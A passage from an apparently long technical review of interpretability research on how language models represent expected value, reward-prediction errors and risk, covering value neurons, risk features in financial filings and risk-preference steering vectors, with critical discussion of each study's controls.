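The probe may also be predicting the chance of being right rather than expected reward, because reward and correctness were the same thing throughout. A prompt that made some questions worth ten points and others one would separate the two. A ten-point question with a 50% chance of success has an expected reward of 5, compared with 0.9 for a one-point question with a 90% chance. Value neurons should be more active on the first question if they track expected reward, and on the second if they track the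 chance of being right.

*How's it going?*, a study from New York University, separated training reward from correctness by training models in a maze where one arbitrary emoji earned a reward and another a punishment. The researchers then extracted a vector for each kind of move. The vector for rewarded moves was more active on correct answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, even among answers given with similar confidence. Steering with the vectors changed the sentiment of the model's writing, its confidence, and how often it backtracked or refused requests. Reward and success may thus share a representation, which would make the name "value neuron" more reasonable. But one of the researchers told a reader that they did not know whether the vectors track the total reward of a route through the maze.

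### Removing value neurons

Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons in a 7B Qwen model to zero, one layer at a time. Without any intervention, the model solved 75.2% of MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Accuracy without a random 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

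Removing these few numbers has a very large effect, while removing random ones does almost nothing. But this does not show that the model needs an estimate of its own success. At 1.2%, the model can barely do mathematics, which is more damage than one would expect from losing a sense of how well it was doing. A simpler explanation is that the model uses these numbers for many purposes, and that the probe relied on them for the same reason. They are also in early layers, so any damage passes to every later layer.

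The revised paper tested part of this explanation by removing components already known to be unusual, such as extremely large activations and "rogue dimensions" (a few numbers that dominate measures of similarity between activations). Removing the rogue dimensions in layer 2 lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 percentage points, and removing the other components lowered it by 2 points or less. Removing the value neurons lowered it by 38.2 points, and also lowered scores by 40.2 points on GSM8K and 16.0 points on ARC.

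Value neurons are therefore not just these familiar oddities. Still, the researchers call their interventions preliminary and list large activations and unstable probes as possible confounds. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication, but the acknowledgement gives no figures from it.

A more specific test would change the value neurons' activations slightly instead of deleting the neurons. If these neurons represent expected success, raising their activations on a hard problem should raise the probe's estimate and perhaps make the model check its work less, without harming its arithmetic. Xu and colleagues describe this kind of steering as a natural next step.

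### Dopamine neurons

Xu and colleagues use the name "dopamine neurons" for numbers in the residual stream that track the temporal-difference error. Suppose a model starts a problem with an estimated 30% chance of success and then finds a key step that raises the estimate to 80%. The error at that step is about +0.5. If its final answer is then wrong, the error is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8.

The first version of the paper selected 50 such neurons in each layer of a 14B Qwen model, using answers whose outcome differed from the early estimate. Its main example is neuron 1517 in layer 5. On a problem the model unexpectedly solved, this neuron's activation spiked around the 300th token, where the model derived an important result. On a problem it unexpectedly failed, the activation fell between the 400th and 600th tokens, where the model made a mistake. The researchers picked neurons that show this pattern,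 so the plots are mainly illustrations. Neuron 1517 also qualified on a second dataset, which is stronger evidence.

The revision adds a numerical test, in which a probe predicts the temporal-difference error for each paragraph of an answer. For errors larger than 0.3, the rank correlation averaged 0.281 across the layers of the 7B model. It was lower at the other thresholds tested, 0.152 for errors above 0.1 and 0.193 for errors above 0.4. The correlation is modest, but using the probe to score reasoning steps during a search raised accuracy on GSM8K from 90.7% to 94.4%.

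Xu and colleagues also connect the two kinds of neuron. When they set the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers to zero, the peaks and troughs of neuron 1517 moved, while zeroing a random 20% changed little. This is weak evidence for a "reward subsystem" because it concerns only one neuron, and an intervention twenty times larger than the one that ruined the 7B model's mathematics would probably disrupt many things.

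### How far the comparison with the brain goes

The name "dopamine neuron" refers to experiments in which monkeys received juice after a light came on. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, dopamine cells at first fired more when the juice arrived, but after training they fired when the light came on, and their activity dipped if no juice followed. The temporal-difference error in the two-move game has the same pattern. It is positive when the agent enters the blue room, zero when the expected payment arrives, and negative when it doesn't.

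Like dopamine cells, neuron 1517 becomes more active after good surprises and less active after bad ones. In the brain, dopamine also helps animals learn by helping to change the connections between cells. A language model's weights stay fixed while it answers a question, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether neuron 1517 changes any later estimate. There is better evidence that the feature Demircan and colleagues found does this, since disturbing it weakened later value signals. Xu and colleagues say that the analogy with dopamine does not establish a biological correspondence.

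Neuroscientists have not settled what dopamine signals either. The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* reports new evidence for temporal-difference errors in the brain, but it also quotes the neuroscientist Naoshige Uchida as saying that other mechanisms support reward learning too. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed a rival theory of dopamine, says the findings do not entirely rule it out. Some dopamine cells also signal variance, so even if a language model's neuron matched dopamine activity perfectly, we would not know whether it tracked reward, risk or both.

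### Why expected reward is not risk

A sure $50 and a coin toss for $100 have the same expected value, V = $50. A neuron that represents only expected value is equally active for both, so its activity cannot explain why a model prefers one of them.

Before the outcome, the temporal-difference error is also the same for the sure payment and the toss. Afterwards, it is zero for the sure payment and either +50 or −50 for the toss. The average squared error for the toss is 2,500, which is its variance. A model could therefore estimate an option's risk from these errors over many rounds, but it would need another component to accumulate their squares. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Demircan and colleagues report such a component.

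Their tasks were also unsuitable for finding it. When the reward is either 1 or 0, the chance of success determines both the expected reward and the variance, so an analysis of right and wrong answers can't vary the variance while holding the expected reward constant. In Llama's two-move game, each choice earned a fixed number of points, so the variance was zero.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) comes closest to measuring the two separately. It uses a model's choices between pairs of outcomes to estimate a mean and a variance for how much the model values each outcome, then trains linear probes to predict both from activations. But this variance measures how variable the model's preference is, not how widely a payoff is spread. A sure $50 has no spread, yet its estimated variance would be large if the model chose inconsistently when offered it.

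### An experiment that would separate them

A suitable experiment would vary expected value and spread independently. The following options all have an expected value of $50:

| Option | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| $50 for certain | $0 |
| 50% chance of $100 | $50 |
| 25% chance of $200 | about $87 |
| 10% chance of $500 | $150 |

The researchers would build similar sets around other expected values, such as $30 and $80. Neurons that track expected value should respond alike to every option within a set and differently between sets, while the activity of neurons that track spread should vary within a set. Ideally, the prompt would list past payoffs from which the model could learn the odds, because a probe might otherwise pick up the printed odds. The largest prize also rises with the standard deviation in this table, so the full design should include options for which this isn't true,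 such as gambles with losses.

In the second half of the experiment, researchers would remove each group of neurons and observe the model's choices. Removing value neurons should make the model worse at choosing an $80 option over a $30 one. Removing spread neurons should not affect that choice but should change which of the $50 options the model prefers. Decoding alone would not be enough, since Lee and colleagues found in their slot-machine study that the direction from which they could decode risk did not affect the model's bets.

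Nobody appears to have run this experiment on a language model. It would work best on a model that is clearly risk-averse or risk-seeking when expected values are equal, because otherwise there would be no risk preference for removing the spread neurons to change.

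## Risk disclosures in financial reports: encoded, but not always used

An annual report might disclose that a company is close to breaching the terms of a loan, which is risk in the everyday sense of danger. *Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) tested whether such a disclosure changes a language model's investment advice. In the paper's main model, the disclosure lost its influence on the advice as the document grew longer, even though risk features remained strongly active on it. Deleting those features had no more effect than deleting random directions.

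### One paragraph in a growing document

Liu and Liu took the annual reports of twelve US companies and wrote a risk disclosure for each, such as a lawsuit settlement or a loan covenant (a condition the borrower must meet) that the company was close to breaching. Every disclosure contained specific amounts. They discarded any disclosure that would have required changes elsewhere in the report to be true. They also wrote five neutral paragraphs of the same length to replace the disclosure.

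They condensed each company's material into a short filing, then added unrelated accounting and legal text to bring the document to 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. The information about the company stayed the same, so a sensible reader would have no reason to give the disclosure less weight in the longer versions. Comparing an excerpt with a full annual report could confuse the effect of length with that of content, since the full report may contain reassuring facts.

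A prompt then asked the model to buy, hold or sell, and the researchers calculated the probability of "sell" from the logits of the three answers. The disclosure's influence at length ℓ is:

Use(ℓ) = P(sell with the disclosure) − average P(sell with a neutral paragraph)

If a model assigned a 23% probability to selling with the disclosure and an average of 20% with the five neutral paragraphs, the influence would be 3 percentage points. Inserting any paragraph changes the answer a little, so the researchers also inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs per company in the same way. These serve as controls, like random directions in a steering experiment. The disclosure has a measurable influence only if its effect is distinguishable from theirs.

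The main model was the 9B base version of Qwen 3.5, which has not been trained to follow instructions. Liu and Liu chose it because ready-made sparse autoencoders existed only for base versions. They also tested the 2B, 27B and instruction-trained 9B versions, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 12B, and two commercial models, qwen3.8-max and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Liu and Liu could not access the commercial models' logits, so they instead asked these models for the percentage chance that the company would default within twelve months.

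### Influence fades while retrieval survives

In separate runs, the researchers asked the model what the filing said about the covenant or lawsuit and checked the answer against a fixed key. The table gives the results for the main model, with influence in percentage points.

| Document length (tokens) | Influence, added text first | Influence, added text last | Companies with correct retrieval |
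|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | +3.2 | +2.5 | 12 of 12 |
| 8,000 | +0.5 | +0.6 | 12 of 12 |
| 32,000 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 12 of 12 |
| 128,000 | +0.4 | +0.1 | 12 of 12 |

At 2,000 tokens, the disclosure clearly had more effect than an irrelevant paragraph. At 8,000, this was true only when the added text came last. At 32,000 and 128,000, the disclosure no longer had a clearly greater effect, although the model could still state the disclosed facts at 128,000. The model never reported finding the disclosure in a neutral version.

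The severity of a disclosed risk still had some effect on the model's judgement in long documents. Liu and Liu wrote seven versions of each disclosure, from almost harmless to near-default. At 2,000 tokens, the average sell probability differed by 23 points between the mildest and most severe versions. At 128,000 tokens, the difference was only 4 points, but the model still put 79% of pairs in the right order, down from 93%.

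The disclosure kept more of its influence on larger models. In the 27B Qwen model, the influence fell from 10.5 points at 2,000 tokens to 3.4 at 128,000, about where the 9B model started. The disclosure raised qwen3.8-max's estimate of default by 6.1 points at the shortest length and 3.2 at the longest, although this decline was not statistically significant. The influence on Llama and Gemma disappeared. The instruction-trained 9B model was an exception to the pattern. At 8,000 tokens and above, the disclosure made the model less likely to sell when the added text came first and more likely to sell when the text came last. Liu and Liu have no explanation for this.

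Another test compared twenty actual annual reports with and without a real risk disclosure. For the 27B model, the disclosure raised the probability of selling by 3.7 points in a short excerpt but had no effect (0.0 points) in the full report, although the model retrieved the disclosed facts in all twenty cases. This evidence is weaker because the confidence interval for the excerpts just includes zero and the main 9B model did not respond to real disclosures even in excerpts.

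The comparison between retrieval and judgement is slightly uneven because the retrieval question names the covenant or lawsuit to look for, while the investment question gives no such hint. A person might likewise answer correctly when asked about a lawsuit but not think of it when asked whether to sell.

Measuring influence in probabilities may also exaggerate the decline. The same change in log-odds changes a probability less when the probability is close to zero. Adding 0.4 to the log-odds turns 50% into 60%, but 5% into only 7%. Subtracting the neutral average does not correct for this effect, and the added text did make the models more optimistic.

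The squeeze is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model's judgement could still change in long documents. When the model answered the retrieval question first and its answer then appeared beside the investment question, the disclosure raised the sell probability by 8.5 points at 128,000 tokens. A structured summary written by the researchers worked just as well, but a verbatim copy of the disclosure raised the probability by only 1.3 points.

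This kind of failure also occurs in tasks unrelated to risk. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve everything they needed.

### Risk features at the disclosure and at the decision

Liu and Liu then examined the 9B base model's activations on the disclosure and at the last token before the answer, which they call the decision position.

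They fixed the set of risk features in advance so that they could not pick features to suit the results. They ran a separate set of labelled sentences through the model and, at each layer they studied, kept the 24 sparse-autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between sentences about risk and the rest. They then added up these features' activations in the experimental documents.

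Total activation was about sixty times as high on the disclosure as on the neutral paragraphs at 2,000 tokens, and about thirty times as high at 32,000 and 128,000. The ratio fell mainly because activation on the neutral paragraphs was higher in the longer documents, while activation on the disclosure stayed roughly constant. A second method, which ranks the words in the model's vocabulary by how readily each can be read from an activation, gave a similar result. The highest-ranked risk word had a median rank of 80, 52 and 67 at the three lengths, out of more than 100,000 words. The model therefore represented the disclosure about equally well in short and long documents.

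At the decision position, the 24 features did not distinguish the disclosure from a neutral paragraph at any length, even at 2,000 tokens, where the disclosure changed the judgement.

Yet the activations at that position must have contained some trace of the disclosure, even though the 24 features did not capture it. The network computes the logits for "buy", "hold" and "sell" from the final activations at that token, so if the sell probability differs between two documents, those activations differ too.

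The result rules out a strong signal in these features, but the model may still represent risk at the decision position. The researchers selected features that respond to sentences about risk, but by that position the model may have turned the disclosure into a slight tendency towards selling, which need not resemble the language of covenants and default. That tendency might appear in other features, in layers after the ones the researchers examined, or in the part of the activation that the autoencoder does not capture, which was 22–35% of the variance. A signal that moves the answer by only 3 points may also be too small to detect in a sum of 24 features.

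### Deleting the risk features

A feature that is sixty times as active on a risk disclosure as on neutral text may not cause the model's caution. Liu and Liu tested for a causal effect by reducing the 24 feature directions to the eight main directions they span, then deleting those eight from the layer 16 activations at every token of the disclosure. The effect differed from that of deleting random directions by 0.0024, which was not statistically significant.

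Two other tests also found no effect. Deleting the risk directions at the decision position in short documents, or restoring them in long ones, changed the answer by at most half a percentage point, no more than the controls did. The researchers then measured the average difference that the disclosure made to the decision position at 2,000 tokens. Adding this difference at 128,000 tokens moved the answer by 0.0002, less than adding a random vector of the same size did.

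These features were easy to read and strongly tied to the right text, but there is no evidence that the judgement depended on them. The slot-machine experiments show a similar gap between directions that reflect risk and directions that set the bet. The null result for disclosures is limited because the deletion affected only one layer. Earlier layers could already have passed the information to later tokens, and later layers could have rebuilt it. The tests do make it unlikely that the disclosure's influence has to pass through these eight directions at that layer.

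### Transplanting the running summary

Liu and Liu had more success when they intervened on the two routes by which earlier text can reach the answer. Qwen 3.5 has two kinds of layer. In the ordinary attention layers, the model stores a record of every token and can use any of these records later. In the linear-attention layers, it compresses all the text so far into a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that Liu and Liu call the running summary.

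They tested the summary by combining the memories of two documents:

1. Take two versions of a document that are identical except that one contains the disclosure and the other a neutral paragraph.
2. Run the model on each version up to the end of that paragraph and save both kinds of memory.
3. Keep the stored tokens from the disclosure version, but replace its running summary with the one from the neutral version.
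4. Continue with the rest of the document, which is the same in both versions, and measure the model's leaning towards selling.

This is a form of activation patching. In step 3, the disclosure is still available to the attention layers but missing from the running summary. The opposite transplant puts the summary from the disclosure version into the neutral document, whose stored tokens don't contain the disclosure.

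Without any transplant, the disclosure raised the decision score by 0.191. (This score is on a different scale from the sell probability.) Replacing the running summary removed 0.124 of that increase, or 65%. The opposite transplant raised the score by 0.085 in a document without the disclosure, or 44% of the original increase. Each result held for ten of the twelve companies.

Splicing two memories together might disturb the model regardless of what they contain, so the researchers also swapped summaries between two neutral versions as a control. This changed the score by an average of 0.046 in absolute value, which is not negligible next to 0.085, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. The real removal had a larger effect than the control in eleven of twelve companies.

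### Blocking attention to the disclosure

For the other route, Liu and Liu set the attention weights on the disclosure to zero, so that later tokens could no longer attend to it directly. They first did this only in the attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) that responded most specifically to the disclosure. The effect was no different from that of blocking randomly chosen heads. Blocking the heads that seem to carry information from the disclosure was therefore not enough, presumably because other heads can carry it too.

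Blocking all the heads lowered the decision score by about 0.1, while the same block on the neutral paragraph had almost no effect. With that control subtracted, the block removed 44–48% of the disclosure's influence. Another control, which blocked attention to an unrelated stretch of text, gave such erratic results that Liu and Liu report it as a failure and do not rely on it.

| Intervention in documents of 2,000 tokens | Share of the disclosure's influence |
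|---|---|
| Running summary replaced with a neutral one | 65% removed |
| Running summary of the disclosure placed in a neutral document | 44% recreated |
| Attention to the disclosure blocked in all heads | 44–48% removed |

The 65% and the 44–48% add up to more than 100% because the two routes affect each other. When a layer attends to the disclosure, it changes the input that later layers use to update their running summaries. The difference between the two shares was not statistically significant, so neither route is clearly more important. Both findings come from one model with an unusual design. Llama has no recurrent state to transplant, and the disclosure affected it too little to measure attention's share precisely.

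One patching result shows why the choice of control matters. In documents of 128,000 tokens, the researchers replaced the outputs of the selected heads with those from a 2,000-token document containing the disclosure. This raised the decision score by 0.206, while outputs from a short neutral document raised it by 0.184. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from using activations from a short document, not from restoring the disclosure's lost influence. The remaining 0.022 was not statistically significant.

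The transplants and the blocking of all heads were done only at 2,000 tokens. They identify what carries the disclosure's influence when it has any, but why that influence disappears is less certain. Liu and Liu suspect that a fixed-size summary retains less of each fact when it has to cover more text. In documents of 8,000 tokens, moving the disclosure from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens before the question made no difference. Keeping it 1,000 tokens away while lengthening the document to 32,000 tokens lowered its influence by 0.8 points. These results fit their explanation, but attention to the disclosure also fell sharply in long documents, and no experiment varied the summary's capacity.

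### Steering named financial features

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) steered risk features in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* and reached a more optimistic conclusion about them. They used the instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 9B with a ready-made sparse autoencoder of 131,072 features, and steered one feature at a time at every token of the prompt.

In one prompt, the researchers asked the model to split $100 between US Treasuries, described as "low risk and low return", and a fund tracking the S&P 500, described as riskier with potentially higher returns. They ran the prompt 100 times at each steering strength. The table shows the average dollar amount the model put in the stock fund when they steered each of three features.

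| Steering strength | "Financial risk" | "Financial performance" | "Wealth success" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 47.50 | 27.20 | 29.15 |
| 0 | 38.45 | 38.45 | 38.45 |
| +100 | 29.55 | 54.95 | 50.25 |

Strengthening the "financial risk" feature moved about $9 out of stocks, and weakening it moved about $9 into them. In a second prompt, the model chose between a technology start-up and a municipal bond fund. Without steering, it almost always chose the start-up, but it chose the bond fund 28% of the time when the risk feature was set to +100.

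The changes go in the expected direction and reverse when the sign of the push is reversed. However, the "financial performance" feature changed the split by about $28 between the two extremes, compared with $18 for "financial risk". The split between stocks and bonds therefore depends on more than a representation of risk, and a model could put less in stocks because it expects lower returns. The prompts also label the options as high or low risk and give no payoffs or probabilities. A feature that gave more weight to the word "risk" could produce the same result without changing how the model handles a gamble with stated odds.

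Chen and colleagues also steered a feature for positive sentiment while the model predicted from news whether a company's stock would rise. The share of positive predictions was 56% at a steering strength of −100, 64.5% without steering and 77.2% at +100. Trading on the more pessimistic predictions gave better returns relative to volatility than trading on the unsteered ones. This experiment changed how optimistic the forecasts were, which is different from risk aversion.

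A 2026 revision of the paper improves the choice of features. Labels for sparse-autoencoder features normally come from texts that often have nothing to do with finance, so the researchers started from 46 economic topics, including risk aversion. They had a language model write example phrases for each topic and kept the 7,278 features that responded strongly and specifically to one topic.

The revision also sets the strength of steering by its intended effect. If the model has a 40% chance of choosing the safe option, a strength of 50% aims to raise that chance to 70%, halfway from 40% to certainty. The researchers measure how sensitive the answer is to the feature, then calculate how large a change to the feature should reach the target.

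This calibration makes the steering easier to control, but the size of the effect is then partly the researchers' choice. They could calibrate a random direction in the same way, as long as it had some influence on the answer. A fair comparison would measure the strength each direction needs, or apply both at the same strength, but the published steering results do not include this random-direction control. A strength calibrated on one wording of the Treasuries question had almost the same effect on two other wordings, so the result does not depend on a single phrasing. As another check, the researchers apply the steering to choices with a determinate answer, which risk aversion should not affect.

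Another part of the revision offers a way to connect the two papers. To find which features shape a forecast, Chen and colleagues multiply each feature's activation by the answer's sensitivity to it:

contribution = activation × sensitivity

A feature with an activation of 50 and a sensitivity of 0 contributes nothing, while one with an activation of 2 and a sensitivity of 0.1 contributes 0.2. Liu and Liu's risk features may be like the first, activating strongly on the disclosure but having little effect on the answer. The formula is an approximation for small changes, so it would help researchers choose which features to remove, but they would still need to remove them to measure their effect.

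The two sets of results are compatible. Liu and Liu deleted what was already in the activations and found no effect. Chen and colleagues found an effect when they added a push at every token, but they used a different model and a much shorter prompt. Even a push of −100 subtracts the same amount whether or not the feature was active, so it doesn't remove the feature. Setting the feature to its average value, with no other change, would test whether Gemma normally uses it to choose between stocks and Treasuries.

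## Steering gambles with vectors built from the model's own choices

Researchers can build a steering vector for risk from a model's choices instead of from texts about risk. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, did this with the instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 9B, the model Chen and colleagues steered with financial features. Adding the vector made the model more likely to choose gambles, and subtracting it made the model less likely to. However, the vector may instead represent how attractive a gamble is, or favour the answer "A", and the experiment lacks controls to rule these out.

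### Sampling preferences with a chain of choices

Every gamble in the first stage could pay $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities varied. The procedure, adapted from a study of people, had four steps.

1. Show the model two gambles in random order and ask it to answer "A" or "B".
2. Keep the gamble it chose and discard the other.
3. Make a new challenger by drawing three probabilities at random, with every combination equally likely.
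4. Repeat for 3,000 choices, without showing the model its earlier answers.

This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from an unknown distribution by moving through it one step at a time. An attractive gamble survives more challenges, so the chain spends more time on it. To turn that time into a measure of preference, the method assumes that the model follows the Barker acceptance rule. A challenger z′ replaces the current gamble z with probability:

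A(z′, z) = π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

Here π is the attractiveness of a gamble to the model. The challenger's chance of winning is its share of the two gambles' combined attractiveness, so a challenger three times as attractive as the current gamble wins 75% of the time. If these were the only two gambles, the chain would spend 75% of its time on the more attractive one, in proportion to its attractiveness. With thousands of different gambles, this produces a map of the model's preferences over all combinations of the three probabilities.

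The method depends on the model being somewhat inconsistent. A model that always picked the higher expected value would move towards a near-certain $100 and then reject almost every alternative. The map would show its favourite gamble but little about how it ranked the others. This would be a serious problem for the newest models, which mostly follow expected value, but it isn't for Gemma 2 9B.

### From the map to a vector

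Zhu and colleagues then asked Gemma to describe in one word how much each gamble appealed to it, and recorded its activations. At each layer, they used Lasso regression to predict a gamble's position on the preference map from these activations. Lasso chooses the weights w and a constant b that minimise:

(squared prediction errors for preference ≈ b + w·h) + 10 × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The second term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. The nonzero weights show which numbers in the residual stream help predict preference. The researchers scaled w to length 1 and used it as the steering vector. The steering vector is therefore the scaled weight vector of a probe, and it is used to change the same activations the probe was trained on.

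They compared this choice-based vector with two others. For a price-based vector, they asked Gemma how much of a $100 stake it would pay to play each of the same gambles, treated the answers as certainty equivalents, and ran the same regression on them. For a word-based vector, they took the average difference between activations on words such as "danger", "volatility" and "jeopardy" and activations on words such as "safety", "guarantee" and "prudence".

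The word lists mix several meanings of risk. The risk list includes "probability", "chance" and "loss", and the safety list includes "gain". A vector built from these lists might capture danger as a topic, the language of odds, or the difference between bad and good outcomes.

### Four gambles

The main test used four choices between a gamble and a sure amount.

| Gamble | Sure alternative | Expected value of the gamble |
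|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | Win $3,000 | 0.8 × $4,000 = $3,200 |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | Win $5 | 0.05 × $100 = $5 |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | Lose $3,000 | −$3,200 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | Lose $5 | −$5 |

A chooser who followed expected value would take the $4,000 gamble when it was a gain, refuse it when it was a loss, and be indifferent in the other two cases. People tend to do the opposite with the large amounts, taking the sure $3,000 gain but gambling to avoid a sure loss. With the small amounts, they prefer the gamble for gains and the sure amount for losses.

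The researchers added each vector to the residual stream at every token, multiplied by values from -900 to 900. They rescaled the probabilities of "A" and "B" to add up to 100%. They measured steerability as the probability of choosing the gamble under positive steering minus the probability under equally strong negative steering, averaged over the four choices. If positive steering gave 90% and negative steering 20%, the steerability would be 0.7.

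Adding either the choice-based or the price-based vector moved Gemma towards the gambles, and subtracting it moved Gemma away from them. The word-based vector had little effect. Similarly, in a later experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues, vectors built from descriptions of risk-loving people changed questionnaire answers but not play. Vectors built from words about risk seem to work poorly for changing decisions about risk.

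### Ratings and free text

Zhu and colleagues also asked the model to rate the riskiness of 150 activities on a scale from 1 to 7. The list included bungee jumping, betting on horses and passing off someone else's work as one's own. The layer where each vector had the greatest effect depended on the task.

| Vector | Best layer for gambles | Best layer for ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Choice-based | 39 | 8 |
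| Price-based | 39 | 28 |
| Word-based | 41 | 2 |

The researchers compare this to human psychology, where perception comes before decision. But each layer's vector comes from its own regression, so the choice-based vector that changed the ratings at layer 8 differs from the one that changed the gambles at layer 39. The method transferred from gambles to everyday activities, but this doesn't show that a single direction controls both.

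The choice-based vector changed the ratings most in both directions. With negative steering, the word-based vector came second, ahead of the price-based one. In Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model, the word-based vector beat the price-based one in both directions. Vectors built from behaviour are therefore not always better than those built from words, although the paper's discussion says the behavioural vectors consistently performed better.

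In the free-text test, Gemma completed sentences such as "I think cheating on an exam" while the researchers steered its final layer. With the choice-based vector added, it described stealing a cable connection as "a slightly more minor offense" than other theft. It described motorcycling as "a very exhilarating experience" with the vector added and "not for everyone" with it subtracted. The price-based vector had the opposite effect on the motorcycling prompt. Gemma called motorcycling "absolutely amazing" under steering meant to make it risk-averse, and mentioned the dangers under steering meant to make it risk-seeking. The researchers show the most frequent words in each condition but do not score the texts, so this test is mainly an illustration.

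Three of the published completions from positive steering with behavioural vectors contain the word "slightly". One uses it to play down the possible benefit of cheating, a "slightly better grade", rather than a risk. A vector applied at the final layer can directly raise the scores of particular words, so some of the apparent change in attitude may be a greater tendency to write "slightly".

### Two measures of the same preference

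The choice-based and price-based vectors come from the same gambles and activations. They differ only in the behaviour the regression predicted. If both measured the same underlying preference, they should be similar at any layer that represents it.

| Layer | Correlation between the two vectors |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.63 |
| 10 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.48 |
| 41 | 0.64 |

The correlation of 0.64 at the last layer is moderate, since each vector accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other's entries (0.64² ≈ 0.41). Zhu and colleagues interpret the rising correlation as a sign that the vectors' influence converges in deeper layers. This is plausible, because the model has to estimate how attractive a gamble is before it can name a price or make a choice.

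The early layers are harder to explain. At layer 1, the two vectors point in largely opposite directions, and the regressions there may rely on accidental features of the printed numbers. Near layer 10, the vectors are almost unrelated, yet the choice-based vector had its strongest effect on ratings at layer 8. The price-based measure of the same preference probably did not capture what the choice-based vector changed there.

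### Attractiveness is not risk attitude

Both behavioural vectors predict how strongly the model favours a gamble, which depends on expected value as well as risk attitude. Risk-averse and risk-seeking choosers would both prefer a 90% chance of $100 to a 10% chance of $100.

A regression on a chooser's valuations can mostly find expected value even when the chooser is clearly risk-averse. For example, a chooser might value each gamble at its expected value minus 0.004 times its variance. A 50% chance of $100 has a variance of 2,500, so it is worth 50 − 10 = $40 to this chooser. If gambles are drawn evenly from all combinations of the three probabilities, as the challengers were, expected value accounts for about 99% of the variation in this chooser's valuations and variance accounts for the other 1%.

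Gemma's preferences may be less tidy than this. Zhu and colleagues found that its map looked like the predictions of neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory. Still, they could separate the two quantities with their existing data by fitting a vector only to differences in preference among gambles with the same expected value. That vector would be a much better candidate for risk attitude.

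A vector for value alone can have large effects on choices. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted one to Gemma 3 27B's choices, none involving gambles, between pairs of tasks such as mathematics problems and writing requests. They added the vector at the tokens describing one task and subtracted it at the tokens describing the other. The model's chance of choosing the first task was about 99%, compared with 1% when they reversed the signs. The vector also distinguished true statements from false ones, so it seems to represent something as general as whether an option is good.

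Steering one option at a time would help to interpret the vectors of Zhu and colleagues, who applied the same steering to every token. If their vector represented attractiveness, it should have made both the gamble and the sure amount more attractive, so it is unclear why the model moved towards the gamble. Steering may have increased the appeal of gambling in general, since the activations came from questions about how much a gamble appealed to the model. When only one option is steered, a vector for attractiveness should shift choices towards that option, while a vector for readiness to take risks should shift them towards the gamble whichever option is steered.

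The vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues built from models' own choices are similarly ambiguous. The researchers showed each model card games with different odds and payoffs, and scored each game by how many cards the model would turn over. They then subtracted the average activation on the low-scoring games from the average on the high-scoring ones. But a model has good reason to turn over more cards when few of them carry a loss, so the vector may partly represent how favourable a game is.

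Their results do support the general approach. The median effect on play was 42 times the standard deviation of the effects of random directions. About 74% of the effect remained after the researchers removed twelve directions for surface cues, such as larger quantities and answer format. A vector built from a model's choices can therefore have a strong, specific effect on its further choices, even if "risk" is the wrong name for the vector.

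### Steering close to the output

Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so a push at layer 39 leaves the model little room for further computation. At the last layer, the effect is almost mechanical. Apart from a rescaling step, the model computes the difference between its two answer scores as:

logit(A) − logit(B) = h·(u_A − u_B)

The vectors u_A and u_B are fixed for the two answer letters, so steering with c·v changes the difference by c·v·(u_A − u_B) whatever the gamble is. If v happens to point slightly towards "A", a positive c favours "A" and a negative c favours "B". Reversing the sign of c would therefore reverse the effect even if v were meaningless.

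Zhu and colleagues randomised the order of the options when eliciting preferences, but in the test prompt they print, the gamble is option A and the sure amount is option B, and they do not mention reversing them. If the gamble was always option A, the vector may have pushed the model towards the letter A rather than towards risk. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this bias by swapping the labels and averaging.

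The smaller Gemma model chose the gamble with 100% probability in all four cases, including the one where the gamble had a worse expected loss than the sure alternative, and none of the vectors had a noticeable effect. This could reflect an extreme taste for risk, but a model that always answered "A" would produce the same result.

Other small models do choose by position. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 4B to choose between two investments when only one could pay out by the deadline. It chose the other one 47–53% of the time. Its choices largely followed the order of the options, so the near-even split was not due to uncertainty.

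Zhu and colleagues also report no tests with random vectors. A random vector of length 900 in Gemma's 3,584-dimensional residual stream extends about 15 units along any given direction, including the one that separates "A" from "B". Whether 15 units matter depends on the size of the activations, which the paper does not give. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, report that their largest push of 128 was 36–63% of the average activation's length, and describe it as deliberately large. Gilg and colleagues needed a push of only 6%. Both studies also tested a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. It had no effect in Gilg and colleagues' experiment, and had smaller effects with no consistent direction in Mráz and Shenk's.

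The word-based vector partly fills this gap. It had the same length as the other two and hardly changed the choices, so adding a vector of that length was not enough by itself to change them. But one vector can't show how widely the effects of arbitrary vectors vary. The researchers also chose the best layer for each vector using the same four gambles on which they report its effect, which favours layers where it worked by luck. A fair random control would also test each random vector at every layer and score it at its best one. Gilg and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the layer on one set of pairs and measuring the effect on another, with little overlap between them.

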